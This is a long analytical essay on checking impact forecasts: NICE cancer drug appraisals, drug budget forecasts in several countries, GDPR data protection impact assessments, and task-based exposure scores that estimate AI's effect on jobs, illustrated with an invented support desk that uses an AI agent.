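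Both counts rely on what reviewers and committees wrote, and in about a third of appraisals they did not mention the matter. Kang, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *An Assessment of the Maturity of Cancer Survival Data*, instead counted deaths in 301 appraisals from 2011 to 2023. They classed data as highly immature if fewer than 20% of patients had died, or if they could not find a figure. The share of appraisals with such data rose from 16% to 43% after NICE gained a new conditional route in 2016. Some of the rise came from changes in the kinds of cancers, drugs and trials. After adjustment for these, the share rose from 25% to 40%, and this smaller rise could be due to chance.

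Part of the reason is that regulators now license promising cancer drugs on early results and NICE tries to keep pace. Companies may also have had an incentive to apply early, since between 2015 and 2017 NICE refused five of the ten drugs with mature data and none of the 20 with immature data. That advantage had largely gone by 2018 to 2022, when NICE refused one of nine drugs with mature data and four of 57 with immature data. But NICE approved 31 of those 57 for routine use, and it rarely revisits such decisions. Outside the conditional route, Gibbons and Latimer found only one case in those years where NICE reappraised a decision based on immature data.

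### Approving a drug and then collecting the data

The conditional route is the Cancer Drugs Fund, which took its present form in July 2016. If a NICE committee thinks a cancer drug might be worth its price but the data are too uncertain, it can recommend the drug for the Fund. The health service then pays for the drug for a limited time while the company's trial continues, and records how its own patients fare. When that period ends, NICE appraises the drug again. This is a form of *conditional approval*, which means permission to start on a limited scale while somebody collects data, with a later decision to widen, change or stop. A regulator could in principle treat an AI agent the same way.

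Waiting produces better data. Gibbons and Latimer studied the 24 drugs that NICE reappraised between 2018 and 2022 after time in the Cancer Drugs Fund, and found that data collection lasted 32 months on average. The share of trial patients who had died rose from 37% to 56%, but about two-fifths of the reappraisals still relied on immature data.

The original forecasts for drugs in the Fund appear to have been sound. In *Bridging the Uncertainty*, published in 2025 by the consultancy Newmarket Strategy, Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa reviewed 24 drugs that NICE reappraised between February 2022 and March 2025. NICE recommended 23 of them for routine use, including five for a narrower group of patients than before. Companies' final estimates of the life years and QALYs gained were broadly similar to their initial ones. Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa conclude that the early predictions were generally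 accurate, and ask whether NICE should send fewer drugs through the Fund. The median time from entry to routine use was 43.6 months.

Okediji, Austin and colleagues at NICE, in *Does Participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund Resolve Uncertainty*, randomly selected 12 drugs and listed the 30 uncertainties that NICE had named when the drugs entered the Fund. At reappraisal, 37% of these uncertainties were resolved, 17% partly resolved and 47% unresolved. In four cases, the drug's advantage over its comparator had shrunk slightly. These preliminary figures were released for a conference in November 2026, and the team expected full results for every drug in the Fund by that autumn.

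The two findings are compatible because a drug can be approved while questions about it remain open. Gibbons and Latimer found that NICE recommended drugs despite remaining uncertainties when their cost per QALY was acceptable. A confidential discount from the company can also make a drug cost-effective even if it works less well than forecast. The approval rate is therefore a poor measure of how accurate the forecasts were. The similar gains are better evidence, but they come from comparing one company projection with another. Long-term survival was still a common uncertainty at the end, so part of each later figure was also a forecast.

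Records of patients in ordinary care provide a check that depends less on the companies. *Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access*, a NICE report by Claire, Adam and colleagues (2025), gives the results of putting health service data on survival and length of treatment into the economic models. Patients in ordinary care typically died sooner than those in the trials, and often stopped treatment sooner too. Sometimes the two effects cancelled out, because shorter treatment costs less. But the cost per QALY rose by at least 20% in five of 11 appraisals, including one where it rose by 199%. For tisagenlecleucel it fell by 22%. Claire and colleagues report that the new figures would probably have influenced the committee in five of the 11.

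NICE's analysts chose these appraisals partly because results in ordinary care seemed to differ from the trials, so five in 11 is probably higher than the share among all drugs. The health service data also had no comparison group, so the analysts assumed that each drug's relative advantage was the same as in its trial, which a sceptic would want to test. Even so, the results show a source of error that a longer trial would not remove, which is that people in ordinary care may differ from people in trials.

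### How many patients, at what cost

A drug can be good value for each patient and still cost more in total than a health service can afford, so manufacturers also forecast the total bill, known as the budget impact. They multiply the number of eligible patients by the share who will take the drug, the dose and the price. The hardest part to predict is *uptake*, meaning how many people start using a new technology, how fast and for what.

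*Estimated Versus Observed Expenditure Associated with Medicines* (Keeping, Deslandes and colleagues, 2019) compared company forecasts of spending with dispensing records for 49 medicines that the national appraisal body in Wales recommended between 2005 and 2013. The combined forecasts were 41% too high in the first year, 52% in the second and 62% in the third. Over the three years combined, 38 of the 49 forecasts were too high, and 42 (86%) were too high in at least one year. Only ten of the first-year forecasts came within 40% of actual spending. Four medicines had no recorded spending in the three years.

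The forecasts ranked the drugs by spending in roughly the right order. The rank correlation between forecast and actual spending was 0.61 in the first year, close to the 0.62 of the invented support-desk forecasts, and 0.72 in the third. It was above 0.85 every year for drugs that cost under £1,000 per patient a year, but between 0.33 and 0.52 for those over £3,000, where a few more or fewer patients can change total spending a lot.

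Keeping and colleagues suggest explanations including slower uptake than companies expected, optimism, new competitors and hospital discounts. Companies also have mixed incentives, since a low forecast can make a drug look affordable. The 49 medicines were mostly new products with a single use, because the records didn't show what doctors had prescribed a drug for. A medicine with an established use would have had some sales history to guide the forecast.

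Forecasts in other countries have been both more and less accurate. Keeping and colleagues cite a 2012 analysis of NICE-approved drugs in England in which 70% of forecasts fell within 40% of actual costs, but it left out drugs with few eligible patients or variable doses. They also cite a study of 260 US drugs in which 42% of analysts' forecasts of peak sales fell within 40% of the actual figure. Each of those was a consensus of about seven forecasts, which may have improved accuracy.

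No standard discount would have corrected the forecasts in Ireland, just as none would have at the British Columbia mines. Lamrock, McCullagh and colleagues (2020), in *A retrospective analysis of budget impact models*, rebuilt 12 companies' models and compared them with pharmacy payments. Six had forecast too much use and six too little. The table gives the ratio of actual to predicted use, valued at list price, for the seven drugs with at least three years of data. A ratio of 1 would be a perfect forecast.

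| Drug | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| C | 5.20 | 1.22 | 0.79 |
| E | 5.90 | 6.37 | 5.77 |
| F | 11.17 | 6.85 | 4.34 |
| G | 1.06 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| H | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| I | 1.72 | 1.79 | 3.28 |

Forecasts that were accurate in the first year were not always accurate later. The forecast for drug G was almost exact in the first year, but by the third year actual use was less than half the prediction. Forecasts for other drugs were inaccurate at first and improved.

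Lamrock and colleagues also tested whether a range would have conveyed the uncertainty better than a single figure. They let every input except the price vary by up to 20% either way and ran each model 1,000 times. Actual use fell inside the resulting range in every year for only three of the 12 drugs, and two of those three had no more than two years of data. The method assumes that the forecaster has every input nearly right, and it can't produce an error as large as the one for drug F. Only 12 of 113 appraisals met the conditions for this audit, so the split between high and low forecasts may not be typical, but the size of the errors is hard to dismiss.

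In Bulgaria, errors in forecast patient numbers grew with time. Kostadinov, Raycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Budget Impact Projections in Bulgarian Health Technology Assessment*, followed 12 medicines approved in 2019. The median ratio of actual to predicted patients was 1.1 in the first year and 1.6 in the fifth, when the ratios ranged from 0.02 to 21.3. The cancer drug avelumab had the highest ratio. Its manufacturer had forecast eight patients for the fifth year, and the ratio implies that about 170 took it. Cobimetinib, another cancer drug, had the lowest, with a forecast of 45 patients and an actual number of about one. Kostadinov and colleagues think avelumab's use grew because doctors began to use it for more conditions and a wider group of patients became eligible. Even an accurate forecast for the original use would have missed this growth.

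The Stockholm region in Sweden is a test case with fewer commercial motives, because the health authority makes the forecasts itself. Its analysts extend the spending trend of the previous four years for each group of drugs and adjust it for events such as new products and expiring patents. Linnér, Eriksson and colleagues (2020), some of whom work for the authority, checked ten years of these forecasts in *Forecasting drug utilization and expenditure*.

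Stockholm's forecasters expected total drug spending to grow by 2% to 8% a year, and their forecasts for the current year were off by an average of 1.9 percentage points. For 106 drug groups, forecasts made early in a year explained 58% of the variation in that year's spending changes, while those made a year earlier explained 5%. Accuracy did not improve over the decade. The largest errors came from the timing of patent expiries, changes in payment rules and the speed at which doctors took up new drugs. In 2014, spending on antiviral drugs grew by 164 million kronor (about €15 million) more than expected, mainly because new hepatitis C medicines spread very quickly. The forecasters had years of sales data for most of the drugs they covered, but an employer introducing its first AI agent would not have comparable data.

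### A forecast that may have defeated itself

In 2015 two injectable cholesterol drugs, called PCSK9 inhibitors, went on sale in the US at list prices of more than $14,000 a year. Trials had shown that they lowered cholesterol but not yet that they prevented heart attacks or strokes. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US organisation that assesses whether drugs are worth their price, estimated in a draft study that the drugs would cost an average of about $20 billion a year if a quarter of eligible patients took one, BioPharma Dive reported. ICER also estimated that doctors and insurers would need to limit access unless the price fell to $2,177 a year.

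*Biased Estimates Miss by Billions*, a PR Newswire press release about an audit of 25 US cost forecasts, compares ICER's one-year cost estimate of $7.2 billion with 2016 sales of $192 million, or 2.7% of the forecast. Amgen, which makes one of the drugs, paid for the audit.

ICER had defended its method before those sales figures existed. Critics had objected to its assumption that, within five years, 75% of patients with an inherited form of high cholesterol and 25% of those with heart disease would take the drugs. ICER (2015) replied that these were estimates of "unmanaged" use, before insurers or groups of doctors imposed limits, and that readers could look up the cost at other levels of uptake. On this account, the forecast applied only to a market without such limits, so low sales in a market full of restrictions can't refute it. ICER had also set a threshold of $904 million a year for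 each drug's effect on the national budget. When critics called this a cap, ICER described it as a trigger for action on price, use and payment.

The reply is fair, but it doesn't cover all of ICER's errors. Snider, Sussell and colleagues, in *Challenges with Forecasting Budget Impact*, examined six of its reports and found that forecast uptake was 7.4 to 54 times actual use. They attribute much of the gap to ICER's assumption of unmanaged use, which it dropped in 2017. But some of ICER's estimates for drugs already on sale were also far off, though they did not rely on that assumption.

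The forecast may have been partly responsible for the restrictions that kept sales down. An insurer that expects to spend billions on a drug has good reason to require doctors to get approval before prescribing it. If it then rejects many requests, few patients get the drug and spending stays far below the forecast.

Some of these steps are well documented. *Trends in PCSK9 Inhibitor Prescriptions before and after the Price Reduction* reports that insurers rejected up to 63% of prescriptions. In one study, only 1,753 of 368,624 eligible patients (about 0.5%) had received a prescription almost two years after the launch. According to the press release, four of the five drugs with the highest cost forecasts faced access restrictions from at least one major manager of drug benefits. Amgen (2017) told ICER that ICER's forecasts had probably led to patients being denied treatment, but Amgen had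 an obvious interest in saying so. ICER's president, Steven Pearson, said in Managed Healthcare Executive's *The Impact PCSK9 Inhibitor Pricing had on Payers, ICER* that the possible cost had drawn people's attention and that ICER's much lower suggested price confirmed what many insurers already felt.

Pearson's last point suggests that insurers might have restricted the drugs anyway. They could already see the price and the lack of evidence on heart attacks, and expensive drugs tend to attract both high cost forecasts and restrictions. Later events also suggest that price limited use. *CPE Exclusives*, from the investment bank Leerink, finds that use by patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, stayed low until 2018. Net prices then fell to about $4,500 a year by 2020, and use began to grow substantially between 2019 and 2020. Nobody can observe the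 same market without ICER's forecast, so it remains unknown how much the forecast was to blame.

A forecast can defeat itself by prompting people to prevent what it predicts. A forecast of job losses from an AI agent might lead a firm to redesign the deployment, and an auditor would then mark the forecast wrong even though it had served its purpose. Forecasters can reduce this problem by publishing two figures, one for what will happen if nobody responds to the forecast and one for what they expect after the likely response. An auditor can score the second figure, but the first, which regulators often need, may never be testable.

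### Effects in trials and choices outside them

In the olaparib appraisal, the estimated gain was off by a little over a factor of two, which was enough to serve as a warning. Errors of that size were common in forecasts of use. In Wales, 23 of the 49 first-year forecasts were more than double the actual spending. Of the seven Irish forecasts in the table, three were off by more than a factor of two in the first year and six by the third.

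This comparison makes the survival forecasts look somewhat more accurate than has been shown, because nobody has checked most of them over the lifetimes they cover. But the gap also appears within single forecasts of cost. Commenting on Snider and colleagues' audit, the blog Healthcare Economist notes that ICER's price estimates were typically 15% to 24% above actual prices, while its uptake estimates for new drugs were wrong by large multiples. Forecasters could largely look up prices, but uptake depended on decisions that insurers, doctors and patients had yet to make.

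Survival forecasts have an advantage over uptake forecasts because they start from measurements of people who took the drug, and the committee's forecast doesn't affect the tumour. Uptake depends on when rival drugs arrive, what insurers will pay for and which new uses doctors find, and the forecast itself can change it. Survival forecasts lose some of this advantage outside the trial, since the health service data in NICE's report showed that ordinary patients may die sooner and stop treatment earlier than trial patients. An employer that has run a careful trial of an AI agent could be in a similar position. It may know how much faster the agent makes a particular task but have little idea how many of its staff will use it next year or for what.

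A short period of real use makes predictions more accurate. *A novel method for predicting the budget impact of innovative medicines* describes a statistical model of spending on new cancer drugs in the Netherlands, built on 25 drugs and tested on 44. Errors were largest when the model had no sales data for a drug, and they stopped shrinking after about ten months of data. Across all the tests, the median prediction was too high or too low by a factor of 1.57. The mean factor was 2.94 because some predictions were very wrong.

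## Privacy assessments: predictions that are seldom checked

Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016) has required organisations to write a data protection impact assessment before they use personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. These assessments have no track record like the one for drug forecasts, because few organisations publish them and the regulation doesn't require anyone to compare the predictions with what happened. Researchers have mostly studied how organisations write the assessments.

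### From the trigger to the signature

Suppose the firm with the online support desk has its AI agent running. The agent's logs record every chat that a worker takes over, and managers now want to use the logs to rank staff.

The firm must first decide whether it needs an assessment. Article 35 of the GDPR always requires one for large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, for large-scale monitoring of public places, and for extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them. For other cases, regulators have published a list of warning signs. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide, *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, gives the rule of thumb that a project with two of these signs needs an assessment. The support desk has at least three, since the firm would be evaluating performance at work, using new technology, and handling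 data about employees, whom regulators treat as vulnerable because they can't easily refuse their employer.

The firm then describes what data it will use, why, who will see them and how long it will keep them. It must also consider whether the plan is necessary and proportionate, including whether it could manage the desk just as well without ranking individuals. If it has a data protection officer, it must ask for that person's advice. It must seek the views of staff or their representatives only "where appropriate".

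The organisation then assesses the risks. The GDPR doesn't prescribe a method, so practice varies. In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted a standard form for public consultation, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026). According to the EDPB's consultation page, national authorities will either adopt the final version or make their own forms compatible with it. The form separates harms that could arise even if everything works as planned, such as a ranking that penalises people who take the hardest chats, from harms caused by faults, accidents or attacks, such as a leak. The organisation rates each risk for likelihood and severity, often on scales of two to five levels. Assessors usually multiply the two ratings and convert the result into a level such as low, medium or high,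 according to the accompanying guidance, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026). The organisation chooses the scales and decides how much risk is acceptable, though a very severe harm may be unacceptable however unlikely it is.

Finally, the firm lists safeguards and rates the risks again. The ratings below are invented and use four-point scales. The firm treats a score of 8 or more as high.

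| Risk to staff | Likelihood × severity | Safeguard | Rating with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager disciplines a worker over a misread log | 3 × 3 = 9 | Managers must read the whole chat first | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Outsiders steal the logs | 2 × 3 = 6 | Encryption, and deletion after 90 days | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Staff avoid hard chats to protect their ranking | 3 × 2 = 6 | Extra credit for hard chats | 2 × 2 = 4 |

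The EDPB's form ends with a choice of four decisions: abandon the project, consult the regulator, proceed, or proceed once certain conditions are met. The risk is high without safeguards, but the firm may proceed with them because it has judged that a rule about reading chats will lower one likelihood rating from 3 to 2, a judgment that nobody outside the firm has to agree with.

After the launch, the GDPR requires the firm to review the assessment where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. In this review, the firm checks whether it is using the data as the assessment described. A firm could therefore pass even if it found that managers were disciplining the wrong people, as long as it had used the data as described.

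### How often regulators see a project first

Article 36 is the closest the GDPR comes to requiring approval before a project starts. If the remaining risk is high and the organisation wants to go ahead, it must first consult the regulator. The regulator has up to eight weeks to reply, can take six more for a complex case, and can pause the deadline while it waits for information. If it thinks the project would break the GDPR, it must give written advice and can use its enforcement powers, including banning the processing. National governments may also require prior authorisation for work in the public interest, such as social protection or public health.

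The firm itself decides whether it needs this review, unlike the applicant for a wind farm in Spain or a drug in England. A firm that rates its remaining risk as medium does not have to contact the regulator.

Few organisations ask a data protection authority for prior consultation. For *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 staff of these authorities in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023, and they reported receiving very few requests. The best country figures are older and come from *The requests for prior consultation* (Osiej and Czarnecki, 2020), which reproduces the replies that regulators had sent to a Polish data protection website. Finland had received 90 requests, Croatia 35, Sweden 30, the UK 10, Latvia and Iceland five each, and Germany one. The Polish regulator had received a request in October 2018 but gave no advice because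 the paperwork was defective.

Requests in those seven countries total 176 over almost two and a half years. By comparison, *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey that asked 29 people how many assessments their organisations had carried out in the past five years. One didn't know. Even counting only the lowest number in the range each of the other 28 chose, their organisations carried out nearly 400. The periods and countries differ, but it seems clear that regulators don't see the great majority of assessments beforehand.

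Organisations may make few requests because their safeguards really do bring most risks down. But the regulators' staff told FRA that the low number of requests, and of assessments generally, suggested that organisations didn't fully understand the risks or how to prevent them. They found this especially striking in the development of AI systems. Osiej and Czarnecki add that, in their experience, Polish managers fear drawing the regulator's attention to their plans. They looked for a link between fines and requests, but concluded that they had too little data to establish one.

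Finland is unlikely to have had 90 times as many high-risk projects as Germany, which has about 15 times its population. Germany's figure may be incomplete, because each of its states has its own regulator. Even so, the spread suggests that local habits and how regulators treat applicants affect the number of requests at least as much as the risk does. Regulators also can't easily catch firms that should have asked but didn't. Some regulators told FRA that complaints took up so much staff time that they couldn't open investigations on their own initiative.

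### What researchers know about the assessments

*Privacy impact assessments in the wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest review of the evidence. It covers privacy assessments in general, which some countries used long before the GDPR. A search of four databases in November 2023 produced 746 records, and 45 studies met the criteria, which excluded purely theoretical work. Only four of the 45 were quantitative. Iwaya and colleagues also appraised 28 qualitative studies and found weaknesses in their methods. They conclude that there is still a shortage of evidence that the assessments work in practice. A legislator who wanted to copy the privacy model for workplace AI could not point to a measured success rate, though the shortage isn't evidence that the assessments fail.

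Hansen and colleagues' survey gives some idea of why the evidence is so thin. Most assessments are individually written text documents, and organisations tend to improvise their methods. Nine in ten respondents used a text template, more than half used something their organisation had developed, and only two respondents used specialist software. Almost half of the teams had two to four members. Representatives of the people whose data were at stake took part in 17% of cases. Only 7% of the organisations published their results, though 41% shared them with outsiders on request.

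In the same survey, just over half of organisations reviewed their assessments at least once a year, and 59% did so when the process changed. Only 24% reviewed them after a security breach, and 7% never reviewed them. The low rate of review after breaches is the most worrying result, because a breach is one of the few events that can show a privacy prediction to be wrong.

Still, 58% of respondents called their results good or very good, and only one called them poor. Respondents were rating their own assessments, and the survey had no outcome data to compare with their ratings. With 29 responses, each person counts for more than three percentage points. Hansen and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks, so the respondents probably care more about data protection than most, and practice elsewhere may be worse.

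In a trial in Germany in 2018 and 2019, researchers tested an assessment method with twelve organisations, including start-ups, large companies and two cities, in workshops that typically lasted a day. Participants tended to worry about hackers, although the greatest risks usually come from authorised people using data for the intended purpose. They also focused on customers, users and patients, and gave lower priority to risks to the organisation's own employees. Domain experts who knew the daily work often supplied crucial insights that data protection specialists would have missed. This suggests that an employer assessing workplace AI is likely to miss harms to staff unless some of those staff take part. The researchers were testing whether people could use the method, and they did not follow the projects to see whether the risks materialised.

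Another way to test these assessments would be to give the same project to several teams and compare the risks they find and the ratings they assign. If the teams disagree widely, at least some of them must be wrong, and researchers can learn this without waiting for an outcome. There are reasons to expect disagreement. Nwankwo (2021) found in a doctoral thesis, *Towards a Transparent and Systematic Approach to Conducting Risk Assessment*, that most official guidelines lacked clear criteria for identifying threats and for rating their likelihood and severity. The EDPB's new form would standardise how organisations record their results, but they would still choose their own method.

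### What a court and a regulator examined

Legal disputes are among the few occasions on which an outsider examines an assessment closely. Three British cases show what such an examination covers.

South Wales Police used live facial recognition to scan crowds for people on watchlists, and Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the practice. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force's assessment did not meet the legal requirements, which for police are similar to those of Article 35. The court found that the scanning breached the right to private life because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The assessment had assumed there was no breach, so it failed to assess the risks properly or plan for them. The court also held that the force had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable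 steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. It did not decide whether the software was biased.

In February 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, ordered Serco Leisure and associated trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to record staff attendance. More than 2,000 people at 38 leisure centres had been clocking in this way. The regulator's main objection was that Serco had not shown why it needed biometric data when it could have used ID cards or fobs. The regulator could judge whether the data was necessary without forecasting how likely a leak was.

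The same regulator had issued a preliminary notice in October 2023 against Snap, which runs Snapchat, over its chatbot My AI. It provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the privacy risks, particularly to children, before the launch. Snap improved the assessment and the safeguards in it, and in May 2024 the regulator concluded that the new version complied with Article 35. The regulator did not have to establish whether the chatbot had harmed any children in the meantime.

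All three decisions concerned the reasoning behind a project, and none compared a prediction with an outcome. A careful assessment would probably have survived even if its predictions were wrong, and accurate predictions might not have saved a sloppy one. This is a sensible way to enforce a duty to think ahead, but it produces no evidence about how accurate the predictions are. The Serco case may be the most useful precedent for workplace AI, because it shows that a regulator can stop a system on grounds that don't depend on a forecast.

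### Why "unlikely" cannot be wrong

Suppose the support firm rates wrongful discipline as "unlikely", and eight months later a manager disciplines a worker over a misread log. The rating could still have been right, because unlikely things sometimes happen. It could also have been wrong even if no manager ever misread a log. Many environmental predictions were just as vague, but in privacy assessments the vagueness is built into the method.

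The rating lacks a number, a period, and a statement of whose risk it describes, and this last omission can matter most. If each worker has a 1% chance a year of wrongful discipline, "unlikely" is a fair rating for each worker's risk. But if the firm has 200 support staff and the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of them is wrongly disciplined within a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Two assessors with the same beliefs about the facts could therefore choose the lowest and highest ratings.

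The same problem affects the decision to go ahead. Two assessors might both think that a harm has a 10% chance of happening within a year, but one rates this 2 on the four-point scale and the other rates it 3. If both rate the severity 3, their scores are 6 and 9. With a threshold of 8, the first firm goes ahead and the second has to consult the regulator or find another safeguard, even though they agree about the risk.

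An auditor could in theory pool thousands of ratings and check how often the harms rated "unlikely" had happened. This would require organisations to use the words in the same way, and the survey suggests that they mostly use their own templates. For a harm that occurs in one project in ten, the auditor would also have to follow up 2,000 assessments to reach the minimum that Van Calster and colleagues cite. Some harms would never be discovered, because people often don't know who has seen their data.

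Instead, an assessor could easily write a prediction that the firm's personnel department could check in an afternoon, such as "In the first year, appeals will overturn no more than one disciplinary decision based on the logs".

### The reply that safeguards are the point

Many data protection specialists would say that this criticism misunderstands what the assessments are for. CEDPO, a confederation of data protection officers' organisations, argues in its *EDPB DPIA Consultation Response* that assessments are most effective when business and technical teams can use them "to identify and reduce risks in practice", and warns against treating them mainly as legal reports. On this view, an assessment has done its job if it leads a firm to encrypt its logs, and nobody needs to know whether the chance of theft was 2% or 20%. If the encryption works, the predicted theft doesn't happen because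 the firm acted on the warning.

The researchers behind the German workshops went further and argued that nobody can generally quantify the likelihood or severity of privacy harms in a meaningful way. Some harms are also certain. If managers rank staff by their logs, the staff will know from the first day that they are being watched, and the useful question is how much this matters to them. For such harms, a discussion with the people affected is probably more useful than an estimate of likelihood.

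This reply is convincing as long as the assessment is a planning tool. It is much weaker when the rating decides whether a project may start without outside scrutiny, as it does under Article 36. The firm's prediction of the remaining risk then has legal consequences, and it has the same weakness as the forecasts for the US metal mines, because the firm benefits from a low number and assumes that its remedies will work.

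If safeguards are the point, as the reply suggests, somebody should check whether they work. The EDPB's guidance partly supports this, because an organisation may describe a safeguard as implemented only if it is working in the live system and there is evidence that it works as intended. But the form also accepts planned safeguards. The support firm could promise that managers will read the whole chat before disciplining anyone, then check the access records after three months. If managers had opened the full chat in only 12 of 40 cases, the firm would know that its rating of 6 was too low without waiting for a worker to lose an appeal.

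## Forecasting from lists of tasks

The best-known forecasts of AI's effect on jobs give each occupation an *exposure score*, an estimate of the percentage of its tasks that AI could help with or do. The published scores are free and cover almost every occupation, so an employer could look up the scores for all its staff's jobs in a morning.

### From tasks to a score

The tasks come from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes about 1,000 occupations. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, sorted its 19,265 tasks into three classes. A task belongs in class E1 if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It belongs in E2 if that would take further software built around the chatbot's model, and in E0 if even that would not be enough. An E1 task has a rating of 1, an E2 task ½ and an E0 task 0. The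 occupation's score is a weighted average:

score = Σ*wr* / Σ*w*

Here *r* is a task's rating and *w* is its weight, which is 2 for O*NET core tasks and 1 for supplemental ones. An invented task list for a support worker shows the arithmetic.

| Task | Weight | Class | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer standard questions by chat | 2 | E1 | 1 |
| Correct orders and issue refunds | 2 | E2 | ½ |
| Calm an angry customer | 2 | E0 | 0 |
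| Write up notes on each case | 1 | E1 | 1 |
| Train a new colleague | 1 | E0 | 0 |

The weighted ratings add up to 4 and the weights to 8, so the score is 50%.

In a well-known 2023 study, Eloundou and colleagues used this method to estimate that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed to language models, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. These figures give partial weight to tasks that would require additional software, which they expected others to build. Based on the human raters' classifications, the share of workers in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed was 3% without that software and 49% when it was counted in full. Eloundou and colleagues declined to predict when firms would build or adopt the tools.

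In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne produced a similar headline, estimating that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. They scored each occupation as a whole. According to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), a later study that looked at the tasks within each occupation put the share at 9% to 14% across OECD countries. Frey and Osborne gave no date for their 47% either, so neither headline can be checked against what happened.

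### How much depends on the rater

Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 rate tasks, and the two agreed on about 66% of the ratings used for the main score. The human raters knew language models well but mostly didn't know the occupations.

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores*, had three newer AI models score the same tasks with the same rubric. The highest average exposure score was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores in the same study of employment across US counties. Higher exposure was associated with a statistically significant fall in employment when they used one model's scores, but with a small rise that could have been chance when they used another's.

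*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the disagreements were largest for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. This is a problem for an employer with a new AI agent, because the job the agent creates may be supervising it.

AI raters sometimes agree more closely than this. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn* (2026), three other AI models rated nearly 18,000 tasks with a different rubric, and their average scores for occupations were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. A clearer rubric may explain some of the closer agreement. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) traces disagreements among its eight AI raters to different but defensible readings of the instructions, typically about whether a task needs a human. Even when raters agree, their scores can be inaccurate.

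### Counting software that nobody has built

The weight of ½ for E2 tasks matters even more than the choice of rater. *Who Counts as Exposed* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, November 2026) presents a new index for which seven AI models rated every O*NET task, given recent news and research. The models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the classes that depend on further software or on image recognition, compared with 41% in the 2023 ratings. The table shows how many million US workers were in occupations with a score above 50%, depending on the weight given to those tasks.

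| Credit for tasks that need further software | 2023 ratings | November 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| ¼ | 10.5 | 16.8 |
| ½ | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| ¾ | 61.5 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 45.0 |

The new index classifies more workers as exposed than the old one if software that has not been built gets little credit, and fewer if it gets half credit or more. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can determine how much credit is right. The choice matters because the OECD and the International Monetary Fund use task-based scores to describe which workers AI may affect.

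Forecasting is easier for an individual employer. The support firm either has connected its AI to the refund system or hasn't, so the refund task should have a rating of 1 or 0 rather than ½. The invented support worker's score is then 62.5% if the firm has made the connection and 37.5% if it hasn't, compared with the national figure of 50%.

Forecasts for AI agents need a further assumption about adoption. Gupta and Kumar argue that rating tasks one by one understates an agent's effect, because an agent can carry out a whole workflow. Lund and colleagues describe a model in which AI takes over runs of adjacent steps, so the order of the exposed tasks matters as well as their number. If a support worker has to intervene after every step the agent does, the agent frees up little of the worker's day.

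For each task, Gupta and Kumar multiply three numbers: how capable AI is at it, how far an agent could do it without handing over to a person, and how widely firms in the region will have adopted agents. They project that by 2030, 93.2% of the 236 occupations they studied will be at "moderate risk" or above in the San Francisco Bay Area, meaning a score of at least 0.35. The adoption number comes from an S-shaped curve whose settings they chose for each region, and for 2030 it is about 0.91 in San Francisco and 0.69 in New York. An occupation that scores 0.45 in San Francisco would therefore score 0.34 in New York and fall below the threshold, although the tasks and the AI are identical. The projected share of occupations at risk thus depends largely on the forecast of uptake, which was also the hardest thing to forecast in drug appraisal.

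### Testing the scores

The easiest test is whether people use AI for the tasks that a score marks as exposed. Mouchel and colleagues compared the ratings with records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Across occupations, the 2023 scores had a respectable correlation of 0.64 with observed use. They were much worse at distinguishing individual tasks. Among tasks they had marked as at least partly exposed, a task people used Claude for was rated above a task they didn't use it for only 54% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. The figure for the new AI raters was 64% to 67%.

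Even this test makes the 2023 ratings look slightly better than they are, because Anthropic's measure leaves out every task classed as E0 in those ratings. The test also relies on records from one company's customers. *Who Uses AI* (2026) warns that scores built from such records partly reflect who has adopted the platform, as well as what AI can do.

Predicting unemployment is harder. For *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2025), Frank, Ahn and Moro collected monthly counts of people receiving unemployment benefits in each US state from 2010 to 2020, by broad occupation group. They defined unemployment risk as the share of a group's workforce on benefits, and tested how well AI exposure scores from a decade of studies explained its variation across groups, states and months.

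On average, one score explained only 11% of the variation in another, and some scores were negatively correlated. The best single score explained 10.7% of the variation in unemployment risk, and Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1%. A statistical model that combined a dozen scores explained 29.8%. Education, skills, state and season together explained 57.4%, and adding the scores raised this to 75.5%.

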